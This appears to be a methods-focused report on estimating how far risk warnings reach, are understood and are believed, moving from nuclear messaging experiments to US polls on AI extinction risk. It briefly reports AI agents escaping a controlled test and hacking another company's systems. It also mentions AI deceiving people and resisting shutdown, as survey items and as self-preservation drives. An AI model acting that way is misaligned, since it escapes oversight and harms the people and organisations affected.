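Selection models estimate two stages together. In *Dealing with Selection Bias in Educational Transition Models*, Holm and Jæger propose a bivariate probit selection model, which lets the unmeasured causes of passing one stage correlate with those of passing the next. Such models work best with a variable that affects whether people encounter the warning but does not otherwise affect whether they believe it. Statisticians call this an exclusion restriction, and *Correcting sample selection bias with categorical outcomes* (2025) relies on one to handle outcomes with several unordered categories, which here could be "believes", "disbelieves" and "has no view".

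For the tsunami notice, the variable might be whether roadworks closed a resident's usual path past the notice board that summer. Distance from the sea would be a bad choice, because people who live near the water have both more chance to see the notice and more reason to believe it. Good variables are rare, and analysts often misuse the method. *Is the Magic Still There*, a review of studies that used Heckman's selection correction, the best-known one, found important problems in how the vast majority applied it.

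Analysts without such a variable can still test how fragile their results are. Maarten Buis (2008), who wrote a program for fitting these models, recommends adding a hypothetical unmeasured variable, increasing its effect from small to large, and checking whether the conclusions change. The test can show that a result would hold under any plausible amount of selection, but it can't measure how much selection there is.

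Panels, which interview the same people repeatedly, go further because researchers can record people's interest in hazards before the notice goes up and later compare those whose interest was similar. But the people who drop out are not a random group either, and the first interview draws attention to the subject. Panels also cost more, and hardly any exist for the rarest risks. Kause and colleagues (2026), who mapped research on what people know, believe and feel about nuclear weapons, found renewed interest in the field but only limited progress from scattered, one-off studies towards coordinated work.

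Xie concludes that every statistical solution needs extra data or extra assumptions. Randomising exposure provides the extra data. If investigators choose at random who sees the notice, interest can no longer influence who sees it, and a difference in belief between the two groups is the effect of the notice plus chance. However, this removes selection only at the first stage. Comprehension is still not random, so comparing belief between people who understand the notice and people who don't reintroduces selection. To estimate the effect of comprehension, investigators would have to randomise something that changes it, such as whether the wording is clear or vague.

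### An experiment with nuclear weapons messages

Kristyn Karl and Ashley Lytle of Stevens Institute of Technology ran a randomised experiment of this kind in two periods for *Nuclear weapons risk communication* (2020). *Understanding Americans' Perceptions of Nuclear Weapons Risk and Subsequent Behavior* (Lytle and Karl, 2020) appears to describe the same two online surveys. The first had 2,050 participants between April 25 and May 2, 2018, and the second had 1,479 between June 27 and July 11, all of them US citizens. The first sample was better educated than the public, with 41% holding a bachelor's degree or more, compared with 28% in the census figures.

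Participants saw one of four versions of official-style advice or, in the control group, none. The formats included an infographic, a television news report and a public service video. The advice was to "Get Inside, Stay Inside, Stay Tuned", because a building gives some protection from radioactive fallout. *Responding to the threat of nuclear warfare*, an article in The Royal Gazette by Karl, Lytle and the historian Alex Wellerstein, reports that 43% of respondents said they would go against this advice on receiving an alert like Hawaii's false missile warning, and would first try to reunite with their family or leave the area.

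The outcomes correspond roughly to the later stages of uptake. Karl and Lytle measured whether people could recall the recommended action, how confident they were that the message was accurate, and whether they accepted it. They then asked what people intended to do, which goes beyond uptake. Seeing any of the messages improved recall, confidence and acceptance, and those gains were associated with better intentions. All four versions reduced the intention to evacuate or reunite with family, compared with the control group. The infographic worked best of the four.

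Some people in the second survey had also taken part in the first, which let Karl and Lytle look for effects that lasted about two months. Among these returning participants, the intention to get inside rose more steeply with acceptance of the message than among newcomers. Repetition may have helped them absorb the advice, but participants chose whether to return, and those who did may have cared more about the subject.

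People in the control group knew that the survey would ask about "Nuclear Weapons Threat", so they were probably thinking harder about the subject than people usually do, which may have narrowed the gap between them and the people who saw a message. They also skipped the questions about recalling, trusting and accepting the message, since they had not seen one. The comparison with the control group is therefore most reliable for intentions.

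### Scaling the effect by real reach

In an experiment like this one, everybody assigned to a message sees it, so exposure is 100%. Outside the experiment, most people may never see it. To estimate a campaign's effect on the whole population, an analyst multiplies the experimental effect by the share of people the campaign would reach.

Suppose that 55% of people shown a message name the right action, compared with 40% of a control group. These two figures are invented, but the experiment's first survey gives a realistic estimate of reach. In April 2018, 64% of respondents said they had not heard any recommendations about what to do in a nuclear attack, despite months of news about North Korea and the Hawaii alarm. If a new campaign reached 36% of people, as many as all earlier advice together, it would raise knowledge by 0.36 × 15 = 5.4 percentage points, from 40% to 45.4%.

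The multiplication assumes that the campaign reaches people whether or not they have heard the advice before, but 36% of the control group had already heard it. If that earlier exposure taught them as much as the experimental message would have, and hearing the advice twice adds nothing, then 55% of them know the right action. Since 40% of the whole control group knows it, the share among those who had never heard the advice must be about 31.6%. A first hearing would then raise the share who know the right action by 23.4 percentage points.

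| Whom the campaign reaches (36% of adults) | Gain in the whole population |
|---|---|
| Only people who had already heard the advice | 0 points |
| People regardless of what they had heard | 5.4 points |
| Only people who had never heard it | 8.4 points |

Real campaigns probably fall nearer the top of the table than their designers hope, since people reached by earlier advice are the most likely to be reached again. Inattention lowers the gain further. Karl and Lytle excluded participants who finished their long survey in under three minutes, but a campaign can't exclude people who only glance at a poster. If half the people reached ignored the message, the 5.4-point gain would shrink to 2.7 points.

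Economists use a related measure called the persuasion rate, the share of people moved by a message among those it could still move. Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, set out the usual estimate:

persuasion rate = (y<sub>T</sub> − y<sub>C</sub>) / (e<sub>T</sub> − e<sub>C</sub>) × 1 / (1 − y<sub>0</sub>)

Here y<sub>T</sub> and y<sub>C</sub> are the shares giving the desired answer in the treated and control groups, e<sub>T</sub> and e<sub>C</sub> are the shares exposed, and y<sub>0</sub> is the share who would give that answer with no exposure. With the figures above, the rate is 0.15 / 0.64 × 1 / 0.684, or about 34%. Investigators rarely know y<sub>0</sub>, and many substitute y<sub>C</sub>, here 40%, which gives a rate of 39%.

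Jun and Lee show how little the data can establish without such assumptions. If messages never turn anybody away from the desired answer, the persuasion rate must be at least 0.15 / 0.60, or 25%. Given that 36% of the control group had prior exposure, the rate can be at most 53%, but without any information about exposure it could be as high as 100%.

Analysts who start from a real campaign have to do the same calculation in reverse, because they observe the effect on the whole population and have to guess the reach. *Blameocracy* (2025), a study of political rhetoric that assigns blame, estimated how far such rhetoric persuaded people to donate. The same data give a persuasion rate of 0.94% if the rhetoric reached everyone who could have encountered it, and about 9.45% if it reached a tenth of them.

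Campaign organizers may also want to know what share of their apparent successes the campaign caused. *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (2024) describes a backward persuasion rate, which is the same gain divided by the share of exposed people who give the desired answer. In the invented experiment this is 15 / 55, so about 27% of the people who saw the message and named the right action did so because of it.

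Reach can also reverse the ranking of formats. Suppose an infographic raises knowledge by 18 points among people who see it and a television report by 12. If the infographic reaches 10% of adults and the report reaches 40%, the infographic adds 1.8 points across the population and the report adds 4.8. An agency that relied on the experiment alone would pick the infographic.

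## Exposure to and comprehension of warnings about advanced AI

Estimating the population-wide effect of warnings about advanced AI requires knowing how many people they have reached. Pollsters have often asked Americans whether AI worries them, but much less often what they have heard about it or what they think researchers are claiming.

The warning is that AI systems more capable than people could escape human control and cause human extinction or something about as bad. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, signed by many leading AI scientists, that called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes a far stronger claim in its title.

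More warnings came in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Common Dreams reported that Evan Hubinger, an alignment science lead at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10%, but called the risk from present models low. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said Coxon was right. That month, major AI companies also called for slower development and more oversight.

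All these speakers take the danger seriously, but they disagree about how likely it is and what people should do about it, so a survey question has to name the speaker it refers to.

### Five surveys with the same open question

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works to raise public awareness of extinction risks, has asked Americans the same open question five times. Respondents list three events, from most to least probable, that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years. Anyone who lists AI counts as aware. "Robots" and "computers" also count, but "technology" doesn't. Each time, the group recruits about 300 US adults fluent in English through Prolific, a website that finds people to take surveys.

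| Survey | Named AI | Change since the previous survey | 95% interval for the change | Change per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | | | |
| April 2023 | 12% | 5 points | 0 to 10 | 1.25 |
| April 2024 | 15% | 3 points | −2 to 8 | 0.25 |
| December 2025 | 24% | 9 points | 3 to 15 | 0.45 |
| August 2026 | 34% | 10 points | 3 to 17 | 1.25 |

The intervals allow for chance in who happened to take part. For the last step, the standard error of the difference is:

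√(0.24 × 0.76 / 300 + 0.34 × 0.66 / 300) ≈ 0.037

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 7 points either side of 10. The true rise among Prolific users could therefore have been as small as 3 points or as large as 17.

Awareness clearly rose over the whole series, from 7% to 34%, an increase of 27 points, give or take 6. The evidence that the rise sped up is weak. The group suggested that awareness had risen faster in 2026 than in the previous two years, perhaps as fast as after the launch of ChatGPT, and the last column fits this. The pace rose by 0.8 points a month between the last two steps, but the interval runs from −0.3 to 1.9, so a steady climb since April 2024 could have produced the same figures.

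Otto, who reported the December 2025 result for the group, called the method rough and did not think the 24% meant much by itself. Some respondents had not taken the questions seriously, and some had contradicted themselves. He still thought the series showed a robust rise in awareness, which is a fair reading if careless answers were about equally common each time.

The sample sizes also varied a little. The April 2023 survey had 350 people, according to the Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-Risk in the News*, which gives the first two figures more exactly as 6.9% and 12.3%. It calls this growth of 178%, but the later figure is 178% of the earlier one, so the growth was 78%.

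Prolific's users are not a random sample of Americans, which adds error beyond chance. A reader who commented on the Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary*, a report on its first survey, warned that Prolific's users are quite liberal and educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Even a constant lean could distort the trend as well as the level, because YouGov found that concern about AI ending humanity rose among liberals between 2023 and 2026 and stayed flat among conservatives. For example, if the share naming AI doubled from 20% to 40% among liberals and stayed at 20% among conservatives (invented figures), it would rise from 20% to 30% in a country split evenly between them, but to about 35% in a panel that was 74% liberal.

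### Why naming AI is not the same as having heard the warning

Like the question about what worries people most, this one mixes exposure with belief and with how people rank dangers. Someone who has read the researchers' arguments and rejects them will list three other things and be counted as unaware.

The group's own experiment shows how large this problem is. In April 2023, respondents answered the open question, read or watched one of seven news items about the danger, and then answered again. The group recorded an increase for anyone who ranked AI higher than before or named it for the first time. The Economist's article produced an increase among 52% of its readers, the highest share, and the two Fox News items produced the lowest, around 30%. If 12% of The Economist's readers had named AI beforehand, at most 64% could have named it afterwards, so at least 36% would have counted as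 unaware minutes after reading about the danger. For Fox News, the same calculation gives at least 58%. These figures are rough because each item had only 50 readers or viewers. The shares counted as unaware may also be too low, since people who have just read an article about AI can guess which answer the investigators want.

The measure can also count people who never heard the warning. The group thinks faster AI progress, the "rogue AI summer" of 2026 and heavy media coverage may have caused the latest rise. During that summer, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. Someone who read that news could conclude that AI might end humanity without having heard any researcher say so.

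The limit of three answers also complicates the results, because people may leave out AI in favour of better-known dangers. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), US citizens could choose up to three causes of extinction from a list, and 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic. If memories of COVID-19 fade and fewer people write "pandemic", some will write "AI" instead, even if they have heard nothing new about it.

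The rise from 24% to 34% could therefore have had different causes. If 60% of people had heard the warning in December 2025 and 40% of those named AI, the result would be 24%. The figure could then have reached 34% because the warning spread to 85% of people, with 40% of them still naming AI. It could also have reached 34% with exposure still at 60%, if the warning became more convincing or more memorable to people who already knew of it and the share of them naming AI rose to 57%.

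### Following the news about a slowdown

A Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on September 20, 2026 came closer to measuring exposure. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 69% of the 1,277 US adults surveyed online said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for slower development and greater oversight. The margin of error was 3 points.

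The 69% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll is about twice the Existential Risk Observatory's 34%, mostly because the surveys asked different questions. Reuters/Ipsos described the news and asked for a yes or no, so respondents did not have to remember it unprompted, believe it or rank it against nuclear war. The questions also covered different subjects. A person can know that companies want a slowdown but think they are worried about jobs or hacking, without knowing that some researchers fear extinction. The dates matter too, because the Existential Risk Observatory's last survey came before September's warnings and the coverage that followed.

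Someone can follow the news and dismiss the warning, or avoid the news and get the idea from a film, so neither group contains the other. Dividing one figure by the other would therefore not give the share of news followers who believe the warning.

People often greatly overreport their exposure to news, but false claims probably distort the 69% less than they would a small figure, because fewer people are left who could make them. If 90% of the people who followed the news say so, and 20% of the others falsely claim they did, the corrected figure is (0.69 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or 70%. If 40% of the others falsely claim it, the corrected figure is 58%. These error rates are hypothetical because Reuters did not report a foil item. The word "followed" could also make the 69% too low as a measure of exposure, because someone who saw a single headline might honestly say she had not followed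 the story.

Polls reported later in the autumn measured opinions about AI rather than exposure to warnings. In the AP-NORC poll that the Los Angeles Times covered in October, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. People can hold either opinion without having heard any warning.

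### Hearing about AI in general

Surveys that ask what people have heard tend to ask about AI as a whole. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports a June and July survey of 1,320 US adults from a panel recruited by probability sampling. Of these, 23% said they had heard, read or seen a great deal about AI, 20% a lot, 34% a moderate amount, 19% a little and 5% nothing at all.

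| Group, June–July 2026 | Had heard at least a moderate amount about AI |
|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 29 | 89% |
| Aged 65 and over | 69% |
| Democrats | 81% |
| Republicans | 72% |
| Used AI many times or almost daily in the past month | 91% |
| Had not used AI in the past month | 53% |

These figures cover what people have heard about AI in general, including homework chatbots and data centres as well as extinction. People who hear little about AI of any kind will probably hear little about its dangers, so the figures suggest which groups warnings are likely to miss. Non-users are the clearest case, and 19% of them said they had heard nothing at all. Younger people have heard more, but this may be largely because they use AI tools, which need not expose them to researchers' warnings.

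Answers to this question were unstable in the same survey. The Annenberg researchers had asked 1,240 of these people the same question between February and March, and their two answers correlated at only 0.56. Some people had surely heard more in the meantime, and nobody can have heard less in total, yet the share reporting a great deal fell from 27% to 23%. The drop may be chance, or people may compare their recent news with what they are used to. If the instability were entirely measurement error, a true correlation of 0.40 between exposure and some other trait would appear as about 0.30 (0.40 × √0.56), so researchers looking for predictors of exposure to AI warnings would underestimate most of them.

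### The Netherlands and Britain

In its first study, in December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory also asked Dutch people its open question, and 11% of them named AI, compared with 7% of Americans. The study had 500 participants across the two countries. However they were divided, the margin of error on the difference would be at least 5 points, so the 4-point gap could easily be due to chance.

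In a larger survey, the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2024) asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to name the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. It used a language model to sort the answers into categories, checked the sorting by hand, and weighted the results to match the adult population by age, ethnicity, gender, region, education and vote.

| Cause of extinction | Named without a list, 2024 | Chosen from YouGov's list, 2023 |
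|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear weapons or nuclear war | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
| AI | 9% | 17% |

The share of respondents choosing AI was almost twice as high on YouGov's list as in Rethink Priorities' open question, while the shares for climate change, pandemics and asteroids were lower. Rethink Priorities noted that nearly all its own respondents gave three answers and that YouGov's seem to have chosen about two. That difference should have lowered all of YouGov's figures, which makes the rise for AI more striking. Perhaps people don't think of AI unprompted but find it plausible once they see it, or they do think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly. If the second explanation is right, an open question misses people who have heard the warning and believe it.

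The British survey also supports the idea that people who name one danger are less likely to name another. Voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, tended to be the most likely to name AI, although the party's manifesto did not mention it. Rethink Priorities suggested that these voters were less likely to name climate change, which left them room to name a less obvious danger.

Four months before the British survey, 15% of American respondents named AI in answer to the Existential Risk Observatory's question, compared with 9% in Britain. This difference does not establish that Americans had heard more, because the surveys used different methods. Both recruited through Prolific, but Rethink Priorities weighted its British sample to match the population, while the Existential Risk Observatory did not report doing so. The American coding counted "computers" as AI, whereas the British category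 mentions only robots and AI. The questions also differed in wording, and the Americans had to name "events" and rank them.

Surveys in other languages bring further problems, because translators' word choices may carry different implications. *Komsomolskaya Pravda* (2026) reported that 59% of 1,800 Russians surveyed online in November considered fears that AI might slip out of human control more justified than exaggerated. The question contained the warning, so respondents who had never heard it could still answer. An English version asking whether people are "concerned" would measure worry rather than whether they think the fears are justified.

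The name of the technology can change even within one language. On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reported that the Census Bureau then used the new term in a survey of businesses, with a note giving the old one. The share of firms that did not know whether they used the technology rose to 13.9%, from 9.6% in the previous survey. The bureau has not explained the rise, and nobody has shown that the new name caused it. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems that would surpass people, but an American who says she has heard warnings about superintelligence may now mean warnings about the chatbot on her phone.

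### Where people hear about AI

Data on people's sources of information are also about AI in general. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 US adults, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published the results. Respondents' leading sources of information were social media, traditional news media and science communicators. One in five trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety. Those who did trust someone most often named AI researchers at universities, international bodies, AI researchers at non-profits, and independent technology journalists.

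People seem to get their news about AI mostly from channels other than the experts they trust. A university researcher's warning is likely to reach them through a journalist or a stranger's post. In the Existential Risk Observatory's 2022 study, American and Dutch respondents said they would prefer to learn about the danger from scholarly articles. Few of them are likely to read one, so their answer is probably better evidence of whom they respect than of how a warning would reach them.

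Many people may also not recognise the organisation behind a warning. When Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) showed 1,690 adults a list of AI tools, 90% had heard of ChatGPT but only 51% had heard of Claude, which Anthropic makes. Three months later, several of the most prominent warnings came from people who worked at Anthropic or had just left it. Someone who had heard of neither the company nor its product would have had little reason to take "Anthropic researcher" as a sign of expertise.

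### What people understand

Few surveys have tested whether the public understands warnings about advanced AI. More have asked people how much they know about AI in general. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in March 2026 that 14% of US adults said they knew a great deal about AI, 31% a good amount, 34% just some and 19% hardly anything. The figures were almost the same in April 2025.

Bryson Gillette tested knowledge of what AI can do by asking respondents whether AI already had each of 16 abilities, would have it within some number of years, or would never have it. Respondents did well on film recommendations and translation. Just under half knew that AI systems can deceive people, and fewer knew that systems can act to prevent their own shutdown. The researchers rated 24% of respondents as having high knowledge (12 to 16 correct), 61% moderate (8 to 11) and 15% low.

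Deception and resistance to shutdown are two premises of the warning, so the results show that many people lacked part of the background, but not whether they knew what the warning claimed. A reader could know that researchers fear extinction without knowing what present systems do in tests, just as a resident can know that a tsunami is possible without knowing how one forms.

The scores are another reason to distrust self-ratings. Among the high scorers, 45% described their knowledge of AI as basic. People who claimed advanced or expert knowledge tended to share the low scorers' views, including greater openness to letting technology companies guide development. Some of the people who rated themselves highly may have been judging how well they use AI tools.

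Another gap is that the coding can't tell which danger people have in mind when they write "AI" in the open question. The researchers' warnings are chiefly about AI that escapes human control, but a respondent may be picturing a government with automated weapons. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found the same order in a survey of 2,051 adults that month. But neither poll asked what researchers had warned of, and a person may understand that warning perfectly and still think human misuse is the bigger worry.

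Some people heard a garbled version of the warnings. In *Datapoint* (2023), a Dutch viewer described a talk show on the main public channel that March. According to the viewer, a guest who regularly explains AI on Dutch television misquoted a study in which half of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance that AI would end humanity. He said that of 50% of researchers, 10% believe it will. Taken literally, this means that about 5% of researchers expect AI to end humanity, which makes the warning sound like the firm belief of a small minority. A viewer would fail a comprehension test based on the study even if she remembered his sentence exactly.

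*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) proposes three other obstacles to engaging with extinction warnings, which probably act at different stages. People avoid thinking about death, which could make them scroll past a warning and so reduce exposure. They also underestimate exponential growth, which affects comprehension. Something that doubles every year for ten years becomes 1,024 times as large, but a reader who expects the first year's increase to repeat will imagine it as 11 times as large, and could mistake a warning about the next decade for one about the distant future. Finally, extinction stories give people nothing to connect with their own lives, which mainly affects personalization.

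### AI experts and the off switch

The closest thing to a study of comprehension is a survey of experts. Field (2025) emailed the survey for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* to 1,090 people with training or experience in machine learning, most of whom had published at a leading conference, and 111 took part. They rated their familiarity with several ideas from AI safety research and their agreement with statements about the risk.

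| Concept | Meaning | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of intelligent agents to seek certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal | 63% |

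Among experts familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it. Field suggests that some scepticism about the danger may come from not knowing the research rather than disagreeing with its premises.

These percentages are based on small numbers of people. About 23% of the experts, or roughly 26 people, counted as familiar with scalable oversight, so the 15% is about 4 people and the 41% about 35. The 26-point gap has a margin of error of about 17 points, so it is probably real but could be as small as 9 points. The evidence from a similar comparison for instrumental convergence is weaker. Among those familiar with it, 29% thought future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

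The gap also doesn't show that learning about scalable oversight changes minds. About 10 respondents were AI safety researchers, who know the term from their work and mostly reject the idea of a reliable off switch. They may well have chosen their field because they were already worried. If all 10 were among the 26 and none agreed with the statement, then 4 of the other 16 did (25%), which would cut the gap to 16 points.

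Field's survey included a better test of cause and effect. Each participant read one of four randomly assigned passages and then rated the statements again. Three of the passages warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance. This result does not support the idea that the sceptics only needed to hear the argument, but only 87 people completed this part, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

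Familiarity with a term is also different from understanding the idea behind it. Although 63% of the experts were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, 51% agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is much the same idea in plain words. A public survey that asked about the technical terms would underestimate comprehension.

### A short comprehension test

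Investigators could base a test for the public on the warning's claims. An interviewer would first ask respondents to explain the warning in their own words, then ask five questions, each tied to a named source.

| Part of the warning | Question | Correct answer | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which systems | Which AI does Hubinger think could kill everyone? | Systems that companies may build later | Today's chatbots |
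| What could happen | What danger does the 2023 statement name? | Human extinction | Mass unemployment |
| How likely | What chance did Hubinger give, and over what period? | Above 10%, within a decade | It is certain |
| Why control might fail | Why do safety researchers think an advanced AI might resist being switched off? | Staying on would help it reach almost any goal | It would become conscious and hate people |
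| What to do | What did the 2023 statement ask for? | A global effort to reduce the risk | A ban on all AI |

The misreadings offered as answer options should be ones people actually hold. One of Field's respondents thought the most common misconception about AI risk was that AI would develop consciousness and try to eliminate people, as in many films. Investigators could collect others from the open explanations before writing the final options.

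If each of the five questions has four options, somebody guessing at random has about a 10% chance of getting at least three right and a 1.6% chance of getting at least four right, so four is the safer pass mark. As with the seismologists in Japan, AI safety researchers' answers would help to show which questions are faulty. The question about likelihood would be faulty if it didn't name Hubinger, because Yudkowsky and Soares think the danger is far greater than he does.

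The questions test whether respondents know what a source claims, so an engineer who doubts the claims can still score five out of five. The interviewer could then ask whether respondents think the claim about switching off an advanced AI is true. If Field's experts had answered both the comprehension question about that claim and this one, their answers would have shown how many of the 41% who trusted the off switch did not know the argument against it and how many knew it but were unconvinced.

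## Belief in warnings about advanced AI

Between October 2025 and October 2026, five polls asked Americans in five different ways whether AI might wipe out humanity, and the share who seemed to believe the warning ranged from 27% to 73%. The published results include no test of comprehension, so they show agreement with whatever danger each respondent had in mind.

### Five polls and five questions

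YouGov's poll for Yahoo News was the earliest of the five, and SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) gives its results. Jain's poll for the magazine The Argument came the following year, and the other three followed the warnings of September 2026. The London firm Public First ran one of these for Politico, and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports on it. Quinnipiac University Poll published its own, and Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity* gives the poll's dates and sample. Ipsos ran the third for ABC and The Washington Post, and ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) covers it.

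| Poll | Dates | Sample | What respondents judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo News/YouGov | October 2025 | 1,770 adults | How likely AI is to "destroy humanity" | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| The Argument | May 29 to June 3, 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to "go extinct because of AI" | 27% likely |
| Politico/Public First | September 13 to 15, 2026 | 2,064 adults | The risk that advanced AI "could destroy humanity" | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
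| Quinnipiac | September 24 to 27, 2026 | 1,202 adults | Concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos | Published October 21, 2026 | Adults on Ipsos' KnowledgePanel | The risk of "human extinction due to the growth of AI" | 33% high risk |

These wordings come from published reports, which sometimes paraphrase, so respondents may have read something slightly different.

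### Why one belief produces different answers

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 15% chance that AI will cause human extinction this century. She would tell Quinnipiac that she is concerned, and would probably tell Public First that the risk is moderate. Asked by Yahoo or The Argument whether extinction is likely, she should say no. She would find the Ipsos question hardest to answer, since 15% is high for a catastrophe but low for an everyday event such as rain. The same estimate would make her a believer in two of these polls and a disbeliever in two others.

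The polls agree better when analysts count similar answers as belief in the risk. If only "almost certain" and "significant" count, Politico's result is 37%, close to the 33% who told Ipsos that the risk was high. Politico also counted "moderate", which raised its figure to 63%. *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, from Common Dreams, quotes Politico's summary that 63% of Americans say AI could destroy humanity one day. Someone writing about the same 2,064 people could have led with 17%, 37% or 63%, depending on which answers they counted.

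Quinnipiac's question is the easiest to say yes to. A person can be concerned about something that "could potentially" happen while thinking it very improbable, and a threat to human survival need not end in extinction. Similarly loose wording produced high figures well before the recent warnings. The Star's *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported a May 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61% believed AI could threaten civilisation. Quinnipiac's 73% therefore isn't good evidence of a surge in belief.

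The 26-point gap between Yahoo's 53% and The Argument's 27% is harder to explain, because both polls asked about likelihood. Belief probably didn't halve between October and June, when awareness of the danger seems to have been rising. Sampling voters rather than adults can't account for much of the gap either. In 2023, YouGov found that 60% of people under 30 and 30% of people aged 65 and over were concerned about AI ending humanity. If, hypothetically, The Argument's sample had five percentage points more older people and five fewer young people than Yahoo's, age would lower its result by about 1.5 points. The wording is a more likely explanation. Some people may have taken "destroy humanity" to mean ruining human life rather than ending it, and someone who thinks the chance is one in four might answer "somewhat likely".

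Whether a question sets a deadline, and how distant it is, also affects the answers. Rethink Priorities (2023) asked US adults in April 2023 about extinction from AI within 10 years and within 50. An estimated 9% thought it at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50. YouGov asked in the same month without a deadline, and 44% thought it at least somewhat likely. The two polls used different answer scales, so the deadline explains only part of the difference between 22% and 44%. However, Rethink Priorities' own two figures differ by 13 points, and little besides the deadline changed between its questions. None of the wordings reported for the five recent polls includes a deadline.

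### Naming a cause raises concern

In April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 US adult citizens how concerned they were about the end of the human race before mentioning any cause, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. It then asked about nine causes individually, each time leaving out anyone who had called that cause impossible. Concern was 66% for both nuclear weapons and world war, 53% for a pandemic, 52% for climate change and 46% for AI.

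Taken literally, these answers are inconsistent. Anyone concerned that nuclear weapons will end the human race is concerned that something will, so the general figure should be at least 66%. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific event more probable than a broader one that includes it. A more charitable explanation is that people don't picture any particular cause when they hear "the end of the human race", and naming one helps them do so. All five recent polls named AI, so they probably drew more concern than if respondents had had to think of it themselves. But in 2023, concern about AI was only three points above the general figure, a difference that could be chance.

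Concern was also lower when the cause was vague. In another poll, YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, and 41% were concerned, even though that term includes AI. The comparison is rough because the polls were taken at different times.

A quarter of the 2023 respondents said they were concerned about an alien invasion ending the human race. This question works a little like a foil item for belief, because the result suggests how many people will express concern about almost any catastrophe an interviewer names. One in ten were concerned about all nine causes listed. They made up roughly a fifth of the 46% who were concerned about AI, and their answers are weak evidence of concern about AI in particular.

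### How people's estimates are spread

Asking for a number avoids the vagueness of words like "likely" and "concerned". In *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, Jamie Elsey and David Moss (2023) asked 2,407 US adults on Prolific for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and adjusted the results to match the adult population. The mean was 26% and the median 15%. The most common answer was about 1%, and an estimated 13% of adults would say there was no chance.

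People's estimates varied widely, with a mean of 26% and a median of 15%. The half of adults who gave 15% or less averaged between 0% and 15%, so the other half must have averaged between 37% and 52%. A headline that Americans put the risk at 26% would therefore describe the views of few Americans. Some of the high answers may come from people who said "fifty-fifty" because they had no idea. Elsey and Moss recommend showing the whole distribution, and they caution that people who answer in percentages don't necessarily grasp what the percentages imply.

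AI researchers also gave skewed answers in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares an audience at Harvard with a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, 1,321 of whom answered a very similar question.

| Who answered | Outcome they judged | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, June 2023 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 15% | 26% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
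| Harvard audience before a talk, March 2026 | The same, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded | 40–60% | 50.5% |

The public's median estimate was three times the researchers', even though the researchers judged a wider range of outcomes with no deadline, which should have raised their estimates. On these figures, the typical expert was less worried than the typical member of the public, although people who want the public to take AI risk more seriously often assume the opposite.

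But there is no single expert estimate to compare the public with. Elsey and Moss cite figures from prominent people ranging from 2% for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to over 90% for Yudkowsky. Scoring the public against that range would mark the many people who said 0% or 1% as wrong, but accept both 3% and 85%. The researchers' survey is also three years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since. Hubinger's September 2026 estimate of more than 10% is well above the typical researcher's 5%, even though his covers only the next decade and theirs had no time limit.

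### Separating wording from change over time

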